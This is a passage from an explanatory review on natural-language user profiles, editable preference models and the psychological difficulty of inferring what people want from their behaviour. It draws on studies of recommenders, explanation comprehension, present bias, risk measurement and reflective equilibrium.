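Other systems describe the user in a paragraph. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed writing a profile short and clear enough for the user to edit, and basing recommendations only on that profile. If the system also relies on something the user can't see, editing the profile corrects only part of the model.

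*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) generated profiles from Amazon and TripAdvisor reviews, and its recommendations were about as accurate as those of popular recommenders. However, language models stood in for the users who would write and edit their profiles. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) reuses the generated profiles to check the accuracy claim with openly available models. Tests like these can show that a recommender can use a written profile, but real users may not be able to correct one.

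Spotify uses written profiles for millions of listeners. Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues describe in *Textual User Taste* (2026) how a language model writes each profile from listening records. Listeners can add notes, such as "more jazz", which the model uses when it next rewrites the profile. The researchers also tested how well different descriptions of a listener predicted future tracks, using a score that equals 1 if the right track always ranks first. The profile alone scored 0.937, and Spotify's learned representation of the listener's behaviour scored 0.956. The two together scored highest, at 0.962, so the most accurate version includes a part that listeners can't read.

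A chatbot can also infer details about its user during a conversation. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), 19 people tried an ordinary chatbot, one with a panel showing the demographic details it had inferred about them, and one that also let them change those details and regenerate the answer. The researchers could check the panel against what participants said about themselves. Preferences are harder to check this way, because people are more often wrong about what they want than about their age. Correcting the panel also changes the inferred preferences only indirectly, through whatever the chatbot associates with people of a certain age or education.

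### When the words don't match the model

A fluent profile can still misdescribe how the system will behave. Fazelnia and colleagues added requests to profiles and checked whether the recommendations changed accordingly. Requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of suitable tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%. But "no electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music, because the network that encodes the text responded to the topic but not to the "no". A listener who read the edited profile would not see this error, because the profile stated their request correctly.

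This kind of test detects the mismatch directly by changing one statement, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the recommendations change as the new wording implies. It needs to include negative statements, because without them it would have missed Spotify's problem.

Swapping whole profiles between users is a weaker test. When a language model ranked five tracks for a Spotify listener, it scored 0.656 without a profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile and 0.477 with another listener's. Random order would score 0.46. The profiles contain information about the particular listener, but individual statements in them may still be false, as Fazelnia and colleagues point out.

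In *From Weights to Words*, the same language model names the dimensions and scores the films on them. If it misapplies "historical authenticity", it will probably do so in both steps, and the scores will look consistent. Researchers could detect this by asking people which of two films is more historically authentic and comparing their answers with the fitted dimension.

Dimensions can also overlap. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including "conciseness" and "efficiency", but didn't test them with users. On average, the other dimensions account for 46% of the variation in each, compared with about 17% for the film dimensions. A user who likes short answers could get a high weight on either "conciseness" or "efficiency", so a sentence about only one might be misleading.

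### When people misread a correct description

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, did this with a neural network that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility from six attributes. Participants saw a simpler model that approximated the network, presented as a list of weights, a decision tree of if-then rules, or a mixture of both. The 340 participants each predicted the network's output 40 times, then tried 40 times to reverse it by changing one attribute. They could see the simpler model on only some of the trials.

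| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict the output for wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Reverse the output for wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither rules nor weights are easier to understand in general. Rules worked better for mushrooms, where the attributes' effects were less linear. But people who had learned rules did 11 to 15 points worse when they had to remember them, while those who had learned weights did about as well from memory.

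The last row is the most relevant to editing a preference model, because a user who wants different recommendations also has to work out what to change. Most attempts failed, even though the researchers had excluded 300 other people who did not pass a comprehension check. Ordinary app users would probably do worse.

Rawshan and colleagues had earlier asked 24 students to think aloud, and identified seven strategies. With weights, for instance, some students multiplied and added roughly, while others relied on an impression of which attributes pushed which way. The researchers then built a cognitive model, CoXAM, that chooses among these strategies by

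value = probability of success - γ × expected time

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. It uses ACT-R's account of memory, so a rule that someone has rarely used is harder to recall. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the attempts to reverse the output with rules to people repeating an earlier change, which is quick but usually fails.

CoXAM did well at reproducing different groups' average accuracy at predicting the network's output, with a correlation of 0.91. It fit individuals much less well. Its average scores on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, ranged from 48.8 to 54.1, while random guessing on 40 questions would score 55.5. The researchers also scored it on the same answers they had used to fit it. The strategies are a plausible explanation of the results, but the 43% is an estimate that depends on CoXAM.

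*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a related study with 335 participants, found that explanations can confuse people when they show how important each attribute was to a prediction but not which way it pushed. Among participants who saw these explanations, the strategy that best fit their answers ignored the explanation in 22 to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. In another 3 to 7%, people seemed to memorise patterns in the importance scores, such as answering "type 1" whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. This is a mistake because vinegar taint can be important whether it is high or low. When the explanation also showed the direction, people who weren't answering at random consistently added up the evidence on each side. Listing price as "very important" in a user profile invites the same confusion, which "prefers cheaper hotels" avoids.

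When a model describes the person taking a prediction test, that person could predict many recommendations correctly just by knowing what they like, without understanding the profile. The test should therefore include cases where the model is wrong about them. If the profile wrongly describes a user as loving action films, a user who has read it should predict that the system will recommend the action film, even if they would choose the comedy. Testers could also ask which sentence in the profile the user would change to get the comedy. The same test would work for the threshold rules learned from kidney-allocation choices.

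### When an edit describes how someone wants to be seen

A user may understand a sentence about themselves and still edit it to make themselves look better. In the dilemmas experiment, people could say that they "prioritize" or "downplay" moral integrity, and the low end was described to the language model as compromising one's values for convenience or gain. Few people would describe themselves that way, even if their choices suggested it.

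The evidence that this happened is indirect. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people who reported their preferences honestly apart from occasional slips. With the live settings, five-level edits on dilemmas improved accuracy by 5.7 points for the simulated people and 1.1 for the real ones. The researchers suggest that real people may overstate or understate some preferences. But the simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes, which could explain much of the difference.

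A user's edit can be sincere even if it contradicts their past behaviour. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate profiles written from their own listening and from other people's. Participants preferred their own profiles, though their ratings were only weakly related to how well the profiles worked for recommendation. One participant was sad that their profiles left out Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom played because they didn't know how to find good tracks. Adding these genres would contradict their listening record but might be the most useful correction they could make.

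Predictive accuracy can't settle the matter either. Participants in the film experiment chose what they would rather watch "right now", so someone who removed "You love action" because they wanted to watch less of it could be right about their preference on reflection and still make the predictions worse. The Doritos eater would also make the pantry's predictions worse by telling it to stop buying large bags.

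A better test would tell a randomly chosen group of users that their friends can see their profile and tell the others that it is private. If the first group reports liking documentaries more, the edits depend partly on the audience. To find out which edits serve people well, a company could act on the edits for a random half of users, without telling anyone which half they are in, and later ask everyone whether they were glad they watched what they did. The answers should also be private, since people who exaggerate their love of documentaries in a profile might do the same in a survey.

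## What psychology cannot yet supply

A company can ask users whether they were glad they watched a film, but it can't ask them about everything they do. A model of all of a person's preferences would have to infer most of them from behaviour, using psychological theory to separate what the person values from what else influences their behaviour. Few theories are precise enough for this, and the ones that are precise enough often give different estimates for the same person in different settings.

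### Directions and magnitudes

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that psychologists mostly describe effects by their direction. For example, people rely more on stereotypes when they act automatically. To correct for this, a social network's designers would also need to know how much more.

Suppose people are 12 percentage points less likely to "like" a post if its author belongs to another ethnic group, and 8 points less likely to comment on it. Commenting takes more thought, so the gap would presumably be even smaller if people deliberated fully. If liking scores 80 on a scale of automaticity and commenting scores 40, extrapolating in a straight line gives a gap of 4 points at zero automaticity. But the real curve could level off at 7 points or fall to zero, and more data on likes and comments wouldn't show which. Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook also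 included a survey of what users wanted to see. Kleinberg and colleagues report that users seemed to value posts by friends inside and outside their own group equally. This suggests a gap near zero, if people answered candidly about a sensitive subject.

Their example of an effect that does have a formula is impatience. Psychologists had documented it for decades before economists such as David Laibson modelled it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

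U = u_0 + β(δu_1 + δ²u_2 + δ³u_3 + ...)

Here u_0 is the utility of what happens now and u_1 is the utility of what happens tomorrow. The discounts β and δ are the ones from the earlier example of $5 today or $10 tomorrow, and β applies to everything that isn't immediate.

Suppose a bag of Doritos gives its owner 10 units of pleasure tonight and c units of regret tomorrow, and δ is 1. Tonight, eating it has a utility of 10 - βc. When the owner plans a week ahead, β applies to the pleasure as well as the regret, so the decision depends on whether 10 - c is positive. If the owner eats the bag on 80% of evenings, the Bradley-Terry rule with b = 1 gives 10 - βc = 1.39, and therefore c = 8.61/β:

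| β | Regret (c) | 10 - c |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.61 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 12.31 | -2.31 |
| 0.5 | 17.23 | -7.23 |

The owner behaves identically in every row. If planning ahead shows what they want on reflection, they want the Doritos only when β is above 0.86. People favour the present, but this implies only that β is less than 1, so any of the last three rows could be correct.

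Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that behavioural economists had formalised only a "vanishingly small share" of the insights that matter here. Two of them repeated the complaint in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025), using the gambler's fallacy as an example. A doctor who has just seen many healthy patients in a row may feel that a sick one is due, but inverting the doctor's diagnoses would require a curve showing how the effect grows with each healthy patient. As a second-best option, they suggest training language models on psychology papers and textbooks, though they also cite evidence that these models can seem to understand behavioural economics when they don't.

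The complaint is slightly overstated, because BEAST and Howes and colleagues' theory of context effects predict magnitudes. Part of the shortage may come from how researchers work. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* argues that a field can keep the same restricted assumptions for decades even when other assumptions would predict better. Its example is risky choice, where an open competition in 2015 helped broaden the range of models. If that is right, more competitions could produce more quantitative theories fairly quickly.

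### From the laboratory to the internet

An estimate from one setting can be wrong in another. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared choices between gambles made in laboratories for the 2015 competition with those made by online workers in the choices13k dataset. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The table gives the networks' typical error on test gambles, in percentage points.

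| Model | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Network trained on online choices | 14 | 11 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | 12 | 12 |

The network trained on the online dataset predicted the laboratory choices with a typical error about twice that of the network trained on laboratory data. The online dataset is far larger, so its network should have predicted those choices well if both groups chose in the same way.

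Laboratory and online participants differed most when one gamble was clearly better, such as a 60% chance of $10 over a 50% chance of $10. In most laboratory problems of this kind, 84% to 100% of participants chose the better gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

Thomas and colleagues could explain much of this as noise. They assumed that 27.6% of online participants guessed, and that the rest chose as laboratory participants did but less consistently, with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, these assumptions would predict that 86% of the online participants who weren't guessing would choose it, and 76% of online participants overall. With these adjustments, the laboratory network predicted online choices almost as well as the network trained on them.

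An observer could mistake this noise for a weaker preference. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with b = 1, a 95% choice rate implies a utility gap of 2.94, while 76% implies 1.17. The online workers might value the money just as much but be less attentive. Dominated gambles can help separate the two explanations because the right answer is known in advance. A shopping app could similarly offer the same product at two prices and measure how often people pick the more expensive one.

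The correction is harder to apply to a particular person. The datasets contain only the share of people who chose each gamble, so they can't show whether a quarter of participants guessed all the time or everyone guessed a quarter of the time. In the first case, most people's choices need much less correction than the average suggests. Laboratory behavior may not be the right standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite one comparison in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

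### Measures of risk that disagree

Appetite for risk looks like a parameter that could carry over between settings, since it should affect how someone gambles, invests and drives. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this by giving 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk appetite. Some were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Others asked people how willing they were to take risks, or how often they did things like smoke or gamble. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

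Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, checked the pattern on a much larger scale, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The two studies found these average correlations and reliabilities:

| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
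| Correlation between self-reported attitudes | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between tasks and attitudes | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Reliability of behavioural tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Reliability of self-reported attitudes | 0.68 | 0.61 |

(The reliabilities aren't strictly comparable. The 2017 figures are correlations between the two sessions, and the 2025 figures are estimates of how much of the variation between people isn't random error.)

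A correlation of 0.08 is almost useless for predicting what one person will do. If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone in the more daring half on one task has about a 53% chance of being in the more daring half on another.

Random error explains only part of the disagreement. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.46, the standard correction for error raises a correlation of 0.08 between them to only 0.17. Frey and colleagues still found a clear gap between tasks and self-reports after making such corrections. In the larger study, differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

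Using a model's parameters instead of raw choices doesn't help much. Fitting the same prospect theory equation to three tasks that the Basel and Berlin participants completed gives a median weight on losses of 1.64 times the weight on gains in one task, 1.36 times in another and 0.43 times in the third. The typical person looks averse to losses in the first task and the opposite in the third.

Conclusions about who takes risks can also depend on the measure. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found small but consistent links between greater numeracy or working memory and self-reported tolerance of risk. For behavioural tasks, it found no link on average, and the results varied widely between methods.

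People may still have stable attitudes to risk. Frey and colleagues extracted a general factor from what their measures had in common, and its correlation across six months was 0.85. It reflected self-reported attitudes and habits, and had little or nothing to do with behaviour in the tasks. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with reports by people who knew the participants, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. This suggests that people's questionnaire answers aren't consistent just because they have a fixed self-image. For a user model, asking someone how they feel about risk is therefore probably better than inferring it from a few lottery choices. The answer would still need converting into a utility before the model could use it to choose a pension.

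### Learning rates that don't carry over

Models of learning have a similar problem. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In one, they learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was sometimes misleading. In another, they looked for coins in two boxes, and the box with the coins switched without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always accurate.

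The average learning rate after a reward was 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the button task. These differences can make sense, because old information goes out of date quickly when the coins keep moving. The button model also represents working memory separately, so its learning rate covers only the learning that working memory doesn't explain.

Eckstein and colleagues found no evidence that learning rates generalised between tasks, and some even changed with age in opposite directions. A parameter for noise and exploration generalised better. Its value for a person in one task helped predict its value for the same person in another, though less well than the method would have allowed if the parameter had generalised fully.

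The meta-analysis *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* also reports that parameter values differed consistently between studies, and suggests that researchers could establish norms for each task. In the 2022 study, a learning rate of 0.30 would be about one standard deviation above average for the butterfly task but more than four below average for the box task. Norms would stop a researcher from calling the same person a fast learner in one study and a slow one in another merely because the tasks differ. They wouldn't help if people really rank differently from task to task. A developer would then have to measure each user again in each setting.

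### Whether there is a preference to find

Psychology may lack more than the correct number for a preference, because some psychologists doubt that the preference always exists. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who helped develop the idea that people construct many preferences when asked, studied preference reversal. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $4 and another a 20% chance of $20. Many people would choose the first, but ask a higher price for the second if they owned both. People seem to pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they name a price.

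If we take both answers at face value, the first gamble is worth both more and less than the second. This contradiction has two possible explanations. A person might have a stable utility for each gamble, which choosing and pricing both distort. Or they might work out an exact utility only when asked, and get different results depending on the question. Howes and colleagues took the first view of context effects. *Towards psychology-aware preference construction in recommender systems* (2021) applies the second view to recommender systems, and reviews how personality, emotional states and cognitive biases affect the preferences people form while using them.

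People may have stable values that their answers distort, or they may construct values as they answer. Both views can fit the same answers, because a theory with stable values can add another distortion for each kind of question. But they imply different ways of handling inconsistent answers. If values are stable, an observer should model the distortions and combine the answers, and the estimate should improve as more kinds of question are added. If people construct values as they answer, the combined estimate might not describe anything they would recognise. The observer could still predict their answers, but only to questions like those already asked.

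The evidence on risk supports a mixture of stable and constructed preferences. Frey and colleagues found a stable general factor, but they also suggest that people construct preferences in response to the details of behavioural tasks. Someone could be firmly cautious about money and still have no settled view on whether a 20% chance of $20 is worth $3 or $4. A user model can reasonably treat the caution as stable, but should assign much less confidence to the price.

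Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose someone refuses to read a friend's diary. A model could assign a low utility to reading it, but would miss the reason, respect for the friend's privacy. Adding a weight for privacy would imply that a large enough reward makes reading the diary acceptable, and the person may reject any such exchange.

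A modeller could predict the refusal by using a very large weight, but could not use that weight to work out what the person would say about a new case, such as reading the diary to find a missing friend. The objection matters less for snacks and films, where most people are happy to trade one good thing for another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected agree on these standards. This would reduce the need for a complete model of each user's preferences, but an assistant would still need to know some of them, such as what its user wants for dinner.

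### Reflective equilibrium as a target

Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms should help people reach "reflective equilibrium", a term the philosopher John Rawls used for moral judgements. They apply it to the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. The preference behind that choice need not have existed before the person started thinking.

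They write the error in a decision as

ε(X) = D(X) - D*(X)

where D is what the person chooses, D* is what they would choose at reflective equilibrium, and X covers the person and the situation. Taking choices at face value assumes that the error is zero. Enrolling everyone in a savings plan by default assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. An ordinary recommender assumes that errors average out among similar people.

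The savings programme Save More Tomorrow shows why people might need different corrections. After employees discussed their finances with a consultant, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% arranged to do so at their next pay rise, and 16% decided against any increase. Ludwig and colleagues think an algorithm could have such conversations with far more people.

One way to check whether someone has reached reflective equilibrium is to reframe the decision and see whether they change their mind. The paper that suggests this test calls it imperfect, and one of its examples shows why. Researchers asked students to imagine an airline that has spent most of its budget developing a plane, only to learn that a competitor has built a better and cheaper one. Of these students, 85% said they would spend the remaining $1 million to finish the plane. When the question left out the money already spent,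 most students said they wouldn't spend it. The change shows that the framing mattered, but to conclude that the second answer is the considered one, we also need the principle that money already spent shouldn't count.

Stable answers can also be misleading. Someone who is stubborn or not reading the question may pass the test by giving the same answer in every framing. Someone who has thought hard about two jobs and finds them equally good may fail it, because any small change in wording can sway them. There may also be several stable endpoints. For example, a user might settle on one job if an assistant describes the salaries first, and on the other if it describes the colleagues first. The assistant would then have helped shape the preference it was meant to infer.

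There is also little evidence so far that algorithms help people reflect. Ludwig and colleagues show that GPT-4o can explain why money already spent is irrelevant, and that a language model can rewrite confusing credit card offers in plain language. Such explanations and rewrites would probably help many people, but the demonstrations don't measure whether anyone chose better. An experiment could give some card applicants the rewritten offer and others the original, then ask all of them a year later whether they would choose the same card again.

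### What a partial answer can do

Kleinberg and colleagues think inversion is worth attempting despite these gaps. Their main example of partial success is position bias in search results. People click more on results near the top, partly because they stop reading before they reach the rest. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and researchers used the findings to improve rankings.

A simple version of the correction divides the share of people who click a result by the share who look at it. Suppose 90% of people look at the top result and 30% click it, while 30% look at the fifth result and 15% click it. Of those who look, 33% click the top result and 50% click the fifth, so the fifth should probably move up.

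Correcting for position bias works unusually well because the cause of the bias is visible. A search engine has a record of where it put each result, and can swap two results at random to measure how much position matters. Expedia could use the same method to find out whether customers book the top two hotels because they like them or because they stopped scrolling. Temptation is harder to measure because no one can swap it between two snacks. The correction also recovers only what people would click if they saw everything, so a lurid headline would still do well even if nobody was glad to have read it.

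Another option is to report a range of possible preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to a statistical uncertainty interval. For the crisps eater, four sets of assumptions about temptation, noise and embarrassment gave utilities for crisps ranging from -1.29 to 0.38. Because this range includes zero, an assistant should ask the person before buying more crisps or stopping. If every plausible set of assumptions gave a negative utility, the assistant could act with more confidence.

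Unlike a statistical interval, this range doesn't shrink with more records, and it can mislead if the list of assumptions is incomplete. A developer who didn't think of embarrassment would report a range from -1.29 to -0.62 and wrongly conclude that the person doesn't want crisps.

Neural networks could fill some gaps by learning how the relationship between behaviour and preference varies from person to person. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a survey in which 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes regret it much less. A network could apply this pattern to similar users who never took the survey. With 20 groups of users, 50 kinds of food and 30 answers for each combination, the survey would need 30,000 answers, which a large company could afford.

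The network would learn to predict survey answers, so it would also reproduce any distortion that embarrassment causes in them. It would still treat the athlete who hates eating Doritos like other athletes until it had evidence about that person. In the 2018 competition, no entrant predicted individual people better than the average participant's choices did, though better networks may have improved on that since. But Shah and colleagues found that a network trained without known rewards or a starting assumption about planning can predict actions well and still recover almost none of the reward. A network therefore still needs a theory of how behaviour reveals preference, which it can then personalise.

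### What more data could settle

Many of these gaps are practical. Researchers could measure stereotyping at ten levels of time pressure instead of two, which would show much more of the curve relating them. They could give the same people the same gambles in a laboratory and on a phone, and follow them for several years to see which parameters persist. Few companies have tested whether a user's β for snacks predicts their β for videos, though the experiment would be fairly cheap. A clear failure to predict it would also be useful, because developers would know not to copy β from one app to another.

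Other gaps would remain even with perfect data. Suppose a person plans every Sunday to eat no Doritos, eats them every Wednesday night, and understands what they are doing both times. An experiment could estimate the present-bias parameter β precisely without showing whether it measures a mistake or how much this person enjoys the present. Treating the Sunday plan as the real preference is a judgement about which version of the person should decide. Asking them doesn't fully avoid that judgement, because they may answer differently on Sunday and on Wednesday.

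The developer could let each user make this choice. A pantry's owner could decide whether it should follow the list they write on Sunday or the orders they place at night, and be able to change the setting only with a day's notice. The delay would favour the Sunday plan, so the owner should know about it before they agree.
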